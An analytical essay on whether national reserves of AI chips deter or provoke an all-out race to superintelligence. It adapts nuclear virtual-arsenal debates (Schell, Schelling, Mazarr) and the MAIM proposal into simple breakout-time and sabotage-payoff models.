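# Whether Latent AI Compute Capacity Stabilizes or Destabilizes Deterrence

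## What latent compute capacity is, and what makes deterrence stable

Latent compute capacity is the stock of AI chips and data centers, mostly in ordinary commercial use, that a state could redirect to an all-out project to build superintelligence, AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The term "latent" comes from nuclear policy, where it describes a country that has the technology to build nuclear weapons but has not built them. A dash is a state's all-out attempt to reach superintelligence before its rivals can respond. Analysts disagree about how a large reserve of compute affects the chance of a dash. The reserve may discourage a rival from dashing because the owner could quickly do the same. Some strategists once proposed, on similar grounds, replacing assembled nuclear weapons with "virtual nuclear arsenals", the retained ability to build weapons quickly. A large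 reserve may also frighten the rival into sabotage or tempt the owner to dash.

### The chips and their ordinary uses

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) defines AI compute as the quantity of AI chips operating in data centers, weighted by how powerful the chips are. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the industry, measures compute in H100-equivalents, named after Nvidia's H100 data-center chip. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of sixteen H100s at about $500,000 in 2025. By the end of that year, chipmakers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI thinks between 12 and 16 million of them were running, because new chips take months to install.

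The leading developers used only part of this. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for December 2025 of 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, about 1 million for Meta's superintelligence lab and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. They total a little over 6 million, or under two-fifths of the higher figure for running chips. These estimates are very uncertain, and DeepMind's true number could be anywhere from 1 to 2.5 million. The remaining chips are used to rank posts and advertisements on social media, serve cloud customers, run smaller developers' models, and do work in fields such as biology and robotics. The totals have certainly grown since, because the world stock tripled in 2025 and Epoch AI expected similar growth in 2026.

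These chips are used for training and inference. In training, they process enormous amounts of data to produce a model, adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior. In inference, they run the finished model, for instance to answer a customer's question. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for inference and the rest for research and training. If the company turned away every customer, it could therefore roughly double its compute for research and training. A government that could also commandeer the chips that now rank advertisements would gain far more. The upper limit, which no single state could reach, is all 16 million chips now running, about eighteen times what OpenAI devoted to research and training.

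Compute can be redirected because mostly the same chips run existing models and train new ones. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty to halt the most dangerous AI development, under which inspectors would first determine which of the two a given set of chips is doing, because they can't tell from the hardware alone. Large blocks of chips can also change users by contract, without being moved. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data center, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to its competitor Anthropic.

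A few companies make chips specialized for inference, such as Groq's and Amazon's Inferentia. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) reports that developers could probably repurpose some of these for training without much effort, while others may be unsuitable because they execute operations in an inflexible order. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models also run on clouds that Amazon, Google and Microsoft operate, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that the developer may be unable to reassign that capacity to research. A government could instead order the cloud company to reassign it, so this is more of an obstacle for a firm than for a state. But the size of a country's reserve still depends on its legal and practical authority over the chips' owners, and a count of chips will overstate the reserve of a state whose companies can refuse its orders.

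### Breakout time

Breakout time is the time from the decision to dash until the state has a decisive AI capability. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, use the term for the time a country needs to advance in secret beyond whatever level of AI its rivals will tolerate. For sabotage to deter, they argue, a rival must be able to detect and respond to a dash within that time. If D is the time to detection, R the time needed to respond and B the breakout time, the condition is:

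D + R < B

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival needs three months to notice a dash and two more to stop it. If the breakout time is a year, the rival has seven months to spare. If it is four months, the rival can't stop the dash once it has begun, so any action it takes must come beforehand.

Other things equal, a larger reserve shortens B, since more chips can perform the same computation sooner. Barnett and Scher suggest that countries could lengthen breakout times by dismantling data centers and chip factories, comparing this to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which navies scrapped existing ships. They add that this would help little if AI systems can already automate AI research. Breakout may then be very short even with limited compute, and states might have to delete those systems.

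### Deterrence by punishment and by denial

Deterrence means persuading an adversary not to do something. The think tank Defense Priorities distinguishes two main kinds. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm that would outweigh the adversary's gains, for example when a city's allies would burn an attacker's fields. Deterrence by denial convinces the adversary that it will not reach its goal, for example because the city has strong walls.

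Deterrence by punishment and deterrence by denial differ in timing. Punishment can come after the attack, as nuclear retaliation does, and still deter if the adversary expects it, but denial has to work before the adversary succeeds. A state that already has superintelligence might be able to disarm anyone who wanted to punish it, so a rival cannot safely count on punishment and must rely mostly on denial within the breakout time.

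The best-known proposal to apply such threats to AI is mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. It comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy*, as summarized in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, argues that a state that builds superintelligence will either keep control of it, and can then undermine its rivals' security, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Because both outcomes leave rivals worse off, they have reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds, and the prospect of sabotage should keep states from trying. The available measures form an escalation ladder that rises from espionage to covert operations that degrade training runs,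 then to open cyberattacks, and finally to physical attacks on data centers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the great powers are already close to this situation. To keep it stable, they want states to tell one another how they would escalate, build data centers far from cities, and let rivals see enough of what happens inside them.

MAIM is part forecast and part recommendation, and commentators stress one or the other. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes it as a prediction that great powers, fearing for their survival, will use cyberattacks or even strikes on computing and energy infrastructure to stop a rival. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* presents it as a recommendation that Washington make clear that a rival's destabilizing project "will provoke retaliation".

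That last phrase suggests punishment, as does the name MAIM, which echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. But the sabotage in MAIM is preventive, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* points out that deterrence under MAIM does not come from retaliatory strikes. Sabotage deters mainly by denial, because a project that malfunctions produces no superintelligence. An attack on latent capacity would also punish, since the same chips run the owner's cloud services and much of its commercial software. Destroying them would hurt even a country that had never begun a dash.

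### Stability in a crisis and over years

A threat can deter in quiet times and still make a crisis more dangerous. Thomas Schelling gave the classic account in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). As Acton (2013) retells it in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, if one side's nuclear weapons could destroy the other's, striking first brings an advantage. Each side knows that the other sees this, and the fear of a surprise attack becomes a reason to launch one. A crisis is stable when neither side gains by acting first. Acton adds that perceived gains matter as much as real ones, and that bad advice or misperception can destabilize a balance that appears safe.

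Arms-race stability exists when neither side has reason to enlarge or improve its forces out of fear that the opponent would gain by striking first in a future crisis. Acton treats crisis stability and arms-race stability as one phenomenon on different timescales. A state that fears a first strike can use its weapons within minutes or days, raise their alert level within hours or days, redeploy existing weapons over months, or build new ones over years. One of his examples is the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, who learned in early 1962 that the United States had examined a first-strike plan during the Berlin crisis the previous summer. This seems to have been partly why he sent missiles to Cuba.

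Compute fits this scale fairly well. Building data centers falls at the slow end, where arms-race stability applies. Moving chips from customers to a state project looks more like raising the alert level. In Acton's account, dispersing bombers and submarines makes them harder to destroy but can also send an unintended escalatory signal. Similarly, an owner that gathered its chips purely as a precaution would be taking the same first visible step as one beginning a dash.

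Not everyone accepts that the balance of technology deserves this much attention. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay in the *Texas National Security Review*, argues that the theory is at odds with American practice and even with Schelling's own advice. In 1961, while he was developing the case for mutual restraint, Schelling sent President Kennedy a memo on how to use nuclear weapons over Berlin to frighten the Soviet Union into backing down. Acton defends the concept in modest terms. He accepts that political disputes cause wars, which no advocate of stability denied, but argues that once relations have broken down for some other reason, the weapons should not add pressure of their own. Applying the same standard to compute does not require assuming that chips alone would start a conflict.

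### Two reasons to hurry

*Striking First*, a 2006 RAND study for the US Air Force, distinguishes preemptive attacks from preventive attacks, which politicians often confuse. In a preemptive attack, the attacker believes the enemy is about to strike and would rather strike first than second. Israel's 1967 attack on Egypt is the standard example. In a preventive attack, the attacker wants to stop a rival from gaining a capability later, and prefers to fight now because the balance of power is shifting against it. Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor in Iraq was preventive. International law accepts truly preemptive attacks as self-defense, but usually not preventive ones.

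Sabotaging a reserve that is still serving customers would plainly be preventive. Sabotage in the last weeks of a dash would be closer to preemption, even though a training run is not an armed attack. RAND treats prevention and preemption as ends of a continuum. Anywhere on that continuum, the decision to attack depends on how certain the threat is and how much better off the attacker would be for going first. Political effects count toward that advantage or against it. In October 1973, Israel saw considerable military advantage in preempting Egypt but held back because of the diplomatic consequences.

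Use-it-or-lose-it pressure is the incentive to use a capability now because it may soon be destroyed or lose its effect. With latent compute, each side can face this pressure in its own form. The owner of the reserve may dash if it expects a rival to destroy its data centers, because a dash begun today has some chance of finishing before the attack. The pressure on the owner depends on how vulnerable the capacity is and how likely an attack seems.

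The rival's version concerns the means of sabotage. Barnett and Scher suggest that the number of workable methods may fall toward zero as each side strengthens its defenses and uses up the methods it has. A growing reserve could have a similar effect by adding sites that an attacker must disable. A rival that can cripple the reserve this year but doubts it could in two years has a reason to act now, even if no one is planning a dash. New defenses can therefore reassure the owner while alarming the rival, especially before they are finished.

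Either pressure can set off the other. For example, a rival that fears it is running out of time to act might start preparing sabotage. The owner discovers the preparations and begins to pull chips away from customers. The rival takes this for the start of a dash and strikes. As in Schelling's account of surprise attack, this can happen even if neither government wants it.

A reserve could slow this spiral as well as drive it. If a dash by the rival would only prompt the owner to convert its chips and catch up, the rival gains less by dashing, and an owner confident of catching up can wait. It is hard to tell from actual cases which effect prevails, because a country that adds chips usually also changes its defenses, its secrecy and its relations with other powers. The question is therefore whether enlarging one state's reserve would make either that state or a hostile rival more likely to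 act first if the rival's chips, what each side can see of the other, the available means of sabotage and the dispute between them all stayed the same.

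## The case that a large reserve deters a rival's dash

The idea that an ability to build weapons could deter other countries from building them is almost as old as the atomic bomb. In March 1946 a US State Department committee produced the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines, reactors and other nuclear plants. The plants had to stand on some country's soil, and the authority could not defend them if that country seized them. The committee therefore wanted to spread them among the major powers. Ford (2010), in *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents*, quotes its reasoning that other nations would have similar plants at home, "so that the act of seizure need not place them at a disadvantage". The strategist Herman Kahn later made the related argument that a country able to expand its own forces quickly would make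 it "unprofitable" for others to break an arms control treaty.

### Schell's and Mazarr's proposals

Jonathan Schell, a staff writer at *The New Yorker*, built a plan for nuclear disarmament on this idea in his 1984 book *The Abolition*. Earlier plans had seemed to need a world government to stop countries from cheating, and almost no one wanted to create one. Schell thought a cheater's potential victims could stop the cheating themselves.

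Suppose the nuclear powers have dismantled all their weapons, and one of them secretly starts to build more. The others still know how to make a bomb, so once they discover the cheating they rearm too, which Schell called "a response in kind". He expected this prospect to deter cheating, and wrote, in a line that Ford quotes, that "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint, equation would deter equation". The cheater is the only nuclear power until a rival has its first usable weapons. If that is too short a time to win a war or force concessions, the cheater gains nothing and brings back something like the balance of terror that existed before disarmament. A government that foresees this has no reason to cheat.

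All this depends on the victims rearming quickly, so Schell's treaty would let countries prepare to build weapons and stay at an agreed level of readiness. Solly Zuckerman, a former chief scientific adviser on defense to the British government, reviewed the book harshly in The New York Review of Books. A reader who wrote in to defend it understood Schell to hope that countries could rearm in about a month. Zuckerman replied that this was impossible for a country that had got rid of everything.

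Schell's plan also included defenses against nuclear attack. These would come after disarmament, as The New Republic's *Nuclear Idealism, Nuclear Realism* points out. Ford (2010) explains in *Is “Weaponless Deterrence” Possible?* that good defenses would give a victim more time to arm itself before the cheater could harm it. But defenses would also help the cheater, by shielding it from anyone trying to enforce the treaty.

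The political scientist Michael Mazarr wrote about a version in which countries would keep the parts, in the article *Virtual nuclear arsenals* (1995) and in a book he edited in 1997. The book proposes taking warheads off their missiles but keeping both, along with the guidance systems and fissile material, so that a country could rebuild a few dozen weapons within days or weeks. This goes a long way toward answering Zuckerman, but it gives up much less than Schell wanted. Others thought a few dozen weapons were too few. A 1993 RAND study described a reserve of many hundreds, or even one or two thousand, which a country would rebuild over months.

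American governments have partly accepted this idea. In 2010 the Obama administration said that modernized weapons plants would allow the United States to keep fewer spare warheads. But it kept a deployed arsenal, so its policy doesn't show that factories alone would deter anyone.

By then Schell himself put less weight on rearmament. In The Nation's *Reaching Zero*, he still held that deterrence would not vanish along with the last weapon, but he thought the threatened countries could use conventional forces against a cheater. Attacking a cheater instead of rearming to match it is closer to MAIM than to *The Abolition*.

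### The dasher's lead

In the AI version, the reserve of chips takes the place of the weapons factory. If a rival dashes, the owner takes its chips away from customers and dashes too. A chip reserve is easier to keep ready than a mothballed weapons factory. Ford describes how hard the United States found it to relearn specialized techniques, such as making plutonium cores, after it had stopped using them. Serving customers keeps data centers running and their engineers in practice.

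Whether the threat to match a dash deters depends on how far ahead the dasher would be. As before, D is the time to detection, but there are now two breakout times, B<sub>d</sub> for the dasher and B<sub>v</sub> for the victim. The dasher has its decisive capability B<sub>d</sub> months after it starts. The victim starts D months later, if it responds at once, and finishes after D + B<sub>v</sub> months. The dasher's lead, L, is the difference:

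L = D + B<sub>v</sub> − B<sub>d</sub>

A dasher that gets the capability first must still use it to make its advantage irreversible, for instance by disabling the victim's data centers before the victim catches up. If that takes M months without competition, the dash is worthwhile only when L is greater than M.

The numbers in the following table are invented. The dasher's breakout time is always 6 months, and the victim always detects the dash after 2 months.

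| Victim's breakout time | Dasher's lead | If the dasher needs a 6-month monopoly | If the dasher needs a 1-month monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 8 months | Dash pays | Dash pays |
| 6 months | 2 months | Dash does not pay | Dash pays |
| 4 months | None | Dash does not pay | Dash does not pay |

When the breakout times are equal, the lead is the detection delay. A two-month lead is too short for a dasher that needs a six-month monopoly, but long enough for one that needs only a month. If the victim has fewer chips and needs a year to finish, the lead is long enough in both cases. In the bottom row, the victim has enough chips to finish in four months, which eliminates the dasher's lead and supports the argument for a large reserve. If a one-month monopoly is enough, a victim that takes two months to notice the dash must be able to finish in five months or less.

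Like sabotage, matching a dash is deterrence by denial, but it gives the dasher's rival more time. Sabotage has to work before the dasher's breakout time runs out, while a matching dash can finish up to M months afterward. Matching also holds up better when AI progress speeds up. In the earlier example, the rival needs three months to notice a dash and two to stop it, so sabotage comes too late if the dasher's breakout time is four months. But if the rival could also break out in four months, the dasher would lead by only the three months the rival took to notice, and would fail if it needed a six-month lead. The lead does not change when both breakout times shrink by the same amount. Faster progress would weaken this kind of deterrence mainly by shortening M.

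### Who makes the argument for AI

The full argument is that a large reserve of chips deters a rival's dash because the reserve's holder could catch up before the rival could exploit its lead. This argument is reconstructed here from the nuclear proposals. None of the writers who come closest to making it about AI states all of it, but several defend parts of it.

The economist Li Gan comes closest to the formula in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models two countries that have agreed to pause frontier AI development while their stocks of compute keep growing. Each country therefore has something like a latent reserve, although the model is about the agreement rather than the reserve. If the country that is behind secretly resumes work, the leader can keep its lead only by detecting this and restarting its own program before the follower catches up. In the main example, the follower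 starts six months behind and needs twelve months to catch up, because it relies heavily on copying the leader and has less to copy as the gap closes.

Gan also calculates how likely detection must be to deter cheating, using illustrative payoffs. Leaving aside the cost of monitoring, a country gets 2.5 if both sides keep to the pause, 3.2 if it cheats and the other side does not respond in time, and 1.0 if the other side responds in time and a race follows. Cheating therefore gains 0.7 or loses 1.5, so a 32% chance of timely detection cancels the expected gain. This helps the case for the reserve, since its owner would not need perfect intelligence to deter. But at that detection rate, a government that cheated anyway, perhaps because it valued victory more than Gan assumes, would succeed about two times in three.

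The political scientist Sarah Kreps offers some support on detection in her essay "Racing Toward Clarity", published in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). By artificial general intelligence (AGI) she means AI that can reason, learn and plan by itself across many domains. Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when governments can't tell what their rivals can do or intend to do, so they assume the worst and may attack preventively. Her example is the period from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She concludes that fast progress would be safer than slow progress, provided each side can follow what the other is doing. Governments would need to see information such as test results and the scale of training, which they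 could check by tracking compute and energy use. She also expects AGI itself to help, by forecasting how a rival would interpret a given move.

If governments could see this much, D would be short and a dasher could not expect much of a lead. But Kreps does not discuss latent compute, or whether a state that saw its rival pulling ahead could catch up. Her advice to move quickly is also hard to reconcile with holding chips in reserve. She accepts that a transparent state may lose out to a secretive one, and that China might see an advantage in secrecy. This is a serious problem for the deterrent argument, because a state planning a dash would have more reason than most to hide its progress.

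Miles Brundage, writing in the same collection, thinks speed itself is dangerous because companies in a close race already cut corners on safety and security. Kreps put full AGI 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage expected computers to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. On his timetable, governments would have very little time to agree on the transparency that her argument requires.

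Mazarr does not revive his idea of virtual arsenals in his writing on AI. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he wants the United States to keep investing in AI so that it never falls decisively behind, partly to avoid the fears that "would prompt desperate actions". This supports the earlier point that an owner confident of catching up can wait. Schell argued that a rival who knew this would give up on a dash for nuclear weapons, but Mazarr does not make that argument about AI.

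### When the threat to match a dash would work

The argument assumes that the victim detects the dash promptly, because in the formula every month of delay adds a month to the dasher's lead. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes one way to reduce the delay, by fitting AI chips with a tamper-resistant processor that could prove to other countries what the chips had been doing. The victim would then have to act on the evidence at once, since every month spent arguing about whether the dash was real would also add a month to the lead.

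The argument also assumes that the first state to finish cannot quickly put its advantage beyond its rival's reach. Mazarr gives reasons to think M would be long. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others, so no single moment would let one side dominate completely. Even a brilliant system's scientific discoveries would need validation, and someone would have to manufacture the goods it designed. Defenses could lengthen M further, as Schell hoped they would against a nuclear cheater.

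Gan's model suggests that M could be short. Better AI speeds up AI research, so an 18-month program covers the second half of its capability range in about the last three months. A two-month lead is therefore worth far more near the end than at the beginning. Growth in compute, which doubles every six months in the model, has a similar effect. In a version with two equally matched countries, suppose a cheater needs a head start equal to the first twelve months of full-speed progress. If it starts cheating one year into the pause, it can make that much progress in about seven months. If it starts after two years, it needs less than four. Deterrence may therefore weaken even if two countries build up their reserves together and keep their breakout times equal, because M falls while the detection delay stays the same.

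Whether a dash succeeds also depends on what kind of lead is decisive. In Gan's main example, the leader sits out the full 36-month pause while the follower cheats from the first day and overtakes the leader's frozen AI. Once the leader restarts, it is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. The follower has wasted its effort if only that final stage confers lasting power, but it wins if it can use its temporary lead to cripple the leader's program.

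The victim must also be willing to carry out its threat. A country that rebuilds a familiar bomb is unlikely to destroy itself in the process, but a hurried attempt at superintelligence might end in a loss of control. With Gan's illustrative payoffs, a country that catches its rival cheating gets 1.0 if it restarts and 0.6 if it waits, so it restarts. Gan then substitutes the much higher risks from the scenario the model draws on, where a race from the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. With those risks, the leader would rather let the follower win than join the race, and its threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous. A rival that had read the same risk estimates could reasonably expect a reserve's owner to hold back, however many chips it had.

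Finally, the two sides must be roughly equal, which chips alone do not ensure. A country with better methods could finish first with less hardware, and Barnett and Scher list the effect of secret algorithms on breakout times as an open question. Schell's disarmed powers would have known how to build a bomb, but no country knows how to build superintelligence, so a government considering a dash can only guess at its own breakout time and its rival's. Its decision depends on the lead it expects, so an overconfident government might dash even when its rival's reserve is large enough for the rival to finish first.

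A reserve held by only one side deters the rival from dashing but makes a dash more attractive to the owner. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the owner of a large reserve can break out in 4 months, its rival needs 12, and each would detect the other's dash after 2. If the rival dashes first, the owner starts two months later and still finishes six months ahead. If the owner dashes first, it finishes ten months ahead.

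The Acheson-Lilienthal committee recognized this problem in 1946, when the plants that had made the first bombs were all in the United States. In a passage that Ford quotes, it wrote that other nations would have no real protection except "the security that resides in our own peaceful purposes" or secret programs of their own. The committee meant to remove that incentive to cheat by spreading the plants among nations. Schelling and other critics feared that even equally equipped states would race to rearm in a crisis. The Carnegie Endowment's *Virtual Nuclear Deterrence and Strategic Stability* (2016) looks for conditions under which states would have little reason to rearm out of fear that an adversary might do so first. A state that stood to fall ten months behind would have a strong reason to act early.

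## The case that a large reserve invites sabotage and haste

A state that has not fallen behind may still have a reason to act early. Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, argued that the ability to rebuild nuclear weapons would push even well-matched powers into a race as soon as war looked likely. He was responding to a revived disarmament movement whose members assumed that a world with no nuclear weapons would be safer than a world with some. He could find hardly anyone who had tried to check that assumption.

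### The race to rearm

Schelling starts with what it means for a country to "have" the bomb. Switzerland, he suggests, doesn't really have an army, but it could have one tomorrow if it decided today. A disarmed nuclear power should likewise be judged by how many weapons it could have ready, and how soon. No treaty could reduce that number to zero. Enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of Schelling's refrigerator, and he expected any responsible government to make sure it had some available in a crisis.

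If two such powers were on the brink of war, each would expect the other to start rebuilding, so each would start too. Schelling lists what the winner of that race might do with its first few weapons. It could strike the enemy's laboratories and plutonium stores while it built more, and demand a surrender. It could threaten those strikes unless the enemy let in inspectors or saboteurs to take its program apart. It could try to kill the enemy's leaders. A government could call any of these self-defense. Schelling allows that the two sides might instead agree to rebuild small arsenals together under inspection, but he doesn't sound hopeful.

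Schelling expects governments to prepare for this in peacetime, with hair-trigger plans to rebuild nuclear weapons, practice drills, and lists of other countries' nuclear facilities to hit first. He writes that "every crisis would be a nuclear crisis," and he expects intelligence agencies to have no higher priority than finding other countries' facilities.

Schell's plan relied on the threat to respond in kind, but Schelling points out a serious problem with that threat. A country might respond by hurrying to build a weapon for use against its enemy's nuclear plants, so the winner's first target would be the loser's ability to catch up. The same problem applies to chips. A dash is worthwhile when the dasher's lead is longer than M, the time it needs as the sole owner of a decisive capability. If the victim depends on a few large data centers at known addresses to catch up, M may be only as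 long as it takes to disable them.

Ford compares the problem to the outbreak of the First World War. Germany's Schlieffen Plan depended on early victories, before Russia could finish mobilizing its larger, slower army. Once any power mobilized, the others could not safely wait, so mobilizing amounted to a decision for war. Ford also quotes Kahn, who liked the ability to rearm as a deterrent to cheating but worried about what the winner of a race would do with its lead. If disarmament broke down, Kahn wrote in 1960, the side that was ahead might feel compelled to perform "a great public service" by stopping its opponent before the balance of terror returned. A government could likewise attack a rival's data centers, sincerely believing it was preventing a dangerous AI race.

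Kenneth Waltz, a political scientist who thought that nuclear weapons generally kept the peace, doubted that factories could deter anything. He thought only finished weapons could, and that countries with virtual arsenals would worry constantly about falling behind in how fast they could rearm. He also revived a Cold War scenario called the "Hamburg grab", in which an aggressor seizes a city before its enemy can mobilize, then dares the enemy, once it has rearmed, to start a nuclear war to get the city back. A compute reserve would also take time to ready, so it might deter something slow, such as a dash, but not something that would be over before the owner had converted the chips, including an attack on the reserve itself.

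### Replies from the defenders of virtual arsenals

Mazarr answered that countries were "highly unlikely" to adopt doctrines that called for launching their weapons as they reassembled them. Ford sees no basis for this confidence. If the loser's factories are vulnerable, the winner has a strong reason to attack them, whatever its official doctrine.

Bruce Blair, a scholar who wanted countries to take their nuclear missiles off high alert, expected them to rearm in stages. He thought the first weapons back on alert, together with inactive ones that were safe from attack, would stabilize the rest of the race. Ford objects that if ready weapons make a race safe, countries have little reason to dismantle them. Blair's argument may also be weaker for compute. A few finished warheads can already destroy cities, but a half-finished AI project might not protect its owner unless the systems it has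 produced so far can defend the data centers.

Bollfrass (2009), in *Freezer Burn, Part II*, challenged what he sees as Schelling's premise, that nuclear weapons are so powerful that governments in a major crisis would find them irresistible. Schelling's own essay gives some reason to doubt this. Schelling counts about eight wars that nuclear-armed states had fought since 1945 without using the weapons, including the American war in Vietnam, and he credits a powerful taboo. If governments would hesitate to use a hastily built bomb, being the first to have one matters less. But no comparable taboo restrains the use of advanced AI, and a government that believes superintelligence would be decisive already thinks the race is worth winning.

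In the Carnegie Endowment chapter on when virtual arsenals would be stable, Acton notes that the case for them rests on the realist idea that states must look after their own security, which people usually cite to show that disarmament can't work. Ford's reply to Mazarr identifies the most important condition for stability, which is that the ability to rebuild must survive an attack. Ford says almost everyone who has studied the subject accepts this.

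A compute reserve is hard to protect because an attacker can disable it at several points. Schelling noticed that storing warheads away from their missiles gives an enemy more ways to stop a launch, because the enemy could destroy the missile, the warhead or the means of bringing them together. Ford describes "showstopper" targets in a weapons program, where losing any one could derail the whole effort. A data center similarly depends on its power supply, cooling and network connections, as well as its chips.

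Ford concluded that virtual arsenals were useful mainly to countries that still had nuclear weapons and wanted to keep fewer of them. This suggests one way the AI case may be safer than the one that worried Schelling. His "nervous world" had no nuclear weapons left, whereas the United States and China both have them. Anyone who attacked either country's data centers would risk nuclear retaliation. The attacker might still gain by going first, but it would be risking much more than in Schelling's world.

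### When an attack pays

A simple condition brings these considerations together. Take a rival that is deciding whether to attack the reserve. Let s be the chance that sabotage works, q the chance that the owner dashes and wins if the rival leaves it alone, V the rival's loss if that happens, and C the cost of attacking, including any retaliation. The rival gains by attacking if:

s × q × V > C

If the rival does nothing, its expected loss is q × V. An attack removes a share s of that loss but causes the rival a separate loss of C. The table uses invented numbers, with V at 100 and C at 10.

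| Situation | s | q | s × q × V | Does an attack pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet times | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | No |
| Crisis | 0.5 | 0.3 | 15 | Yes |
| Crisis, with a larger reserve that is harder to cripple | 0.3 | 0.3 | 9 | No |
| Crisis, with a larger reserve that also makes a dash likelier to win | 0.3 | 0.4 | 12 | Yes |

In quiet times the rival sees a 10% chance of a successful dash, so an attack is worth 5, less than the 10 the rival would lose by attacking. A crisis raises the chance to 30% and the attack's value to 15, which makes it worthwhile even though the owner's chips and the rival's means of sabotage have not changed. If the owner has a larger reserve, spread over so many sites that sabotage works only 30% of the time, the attack is worth 9 in the same crisis and the rival holds back.

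But more chips also improve the owner's odds of winning. If they raise q to 0.4, the attack becomes worthwhile again, and at 0.5 it is worth 15, as much as before the expansion. A larger reserve therefore protects its owner only if the added difficulty of sabotage outweighs the improved odds of a dash. The layout matters as much as the number of chips. One enormous new campus would raise q and might do little to lower s, while the same chips spread across twenty sites would lower s more.

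The rival's own chips also affect q. If the rival could match a dash and finish soon afterward, the owner is less likely to win and has less reason to try. Halving q from 0.3 to 0.15 lowers the value of attacking the original reserve to 7.5, which is below the cost of the attack. A rival with a good reserve of its own therefore has less need for sabotage, which may be the best argument for latent capacity on both sides.

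### Striking before the odds get worse

In practice, the rival could wait to see whether the crisis passes, rather than decide once and for all as assumed so far. Suppose that in a year it will learn whether q has fallen to 0.1 or risen to 0.5, which are equally likely, and that no dash could finish before then. Its current estimate of q is the average, 0.3. If s is 0.5, attacking today gains 15 − 10 = 5.

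If s will still be 0.5 next year, the rival should wait. Half the time, the crisis passes and the rival does nothing. The other half, it attacks and gains 25 − 10 = 15. Waiting is therefore worth 7.5 on average, more than the 5 it would gain by attacking today.

Now suppose the owner is building new sites that will cut s to 0.3 by next year. If the crisis gets worse, an attack next year would gain only 15 − 10 = 5, so waiting is worth 2.5 on average, and the rival does better to attack today. The new sites would protect the reserve once finished, but they give the rival a reason to attack before then. The owner could reduce this danger by expanding in quiet times, when an attack would not be worthwhile anyway, or by strengthening its existing sites quickly and without announcing the work years ahead.

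Until the new sites open, the owner is also under pressure to use its reserve before losing it, and even its precautions can provoke an attack. At a q of 0.15, the rival holds back. If the owner then gets nervous and starts moving chips away from customers, the rival might raise its estimate to 0.25. An attack would then be worth 12.5, which gives the rival reason to strike.

However, a failed attack might provoke the dash that the rival feared. In the crisis case, suppose a failed attack would raise q from 0.3 to 0.5. The attack would have a 50% chance of failing, followed by a 50% chance of the rival losing 100, for an expected loss of 25. Adding the attack's cost of 10 brings the total to 35, compared with 30 if the rival does nothing. The rival should therefore hold back, although it would attack under the simple condition. The risk of provocation matters more when s is low, so it adds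 to the protection that a large and scattered reserve gives.

### How likely leaders are to attack

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), a RAND study also published as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, examines what might lead a state to attack over artificial general intelligence (AGI). It identifies four variables: how leaders expect the balance of power to shift, how well different kinds of preventive action would work, how much each would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable.

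Expected shifts in power correspond roughly to V, effectiveness to s and cost to C. The belief that conflict is inevitable raises q, and it also makes attacking now seem less costly, because a leader who expects to fight the rival eventually also expects the country to bear much of the cost of war anyway. Burdette and Demelash count excessive demands from a stronger rival as "conflict" even if there is no fighting, so a leader could feel this pressure without expecting an invasion.

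After working through three scenarios, they conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state is relatively more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. This may be because a state that already has AGI knows what AGI can do and could use it to make sabotage more effective.

For a compute reserve, this means the danger is greatest late, after one state has dashed and won. That state would be the most likely attacker, and its target would be the chips its rival was using to try to catch up. An ordinary reserve in peacetime would be in less danger. But the finding weakens the idea that a state can deter a dash by threatening to match it, because the rival would need its chips most when the winner had the most reason to destroy them.

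Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the study's finding that the odds of attack are highest when leaders expect explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages from AGI, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for whoever develops it first. Slow adoption would make an attack less likely, because a lagging state would think it had time to catch up. Clark sees an awkward trade-off for people who advise governments, because leaders need to know how powerful AI might become, but those who are convinced of it will also be readier to use force.

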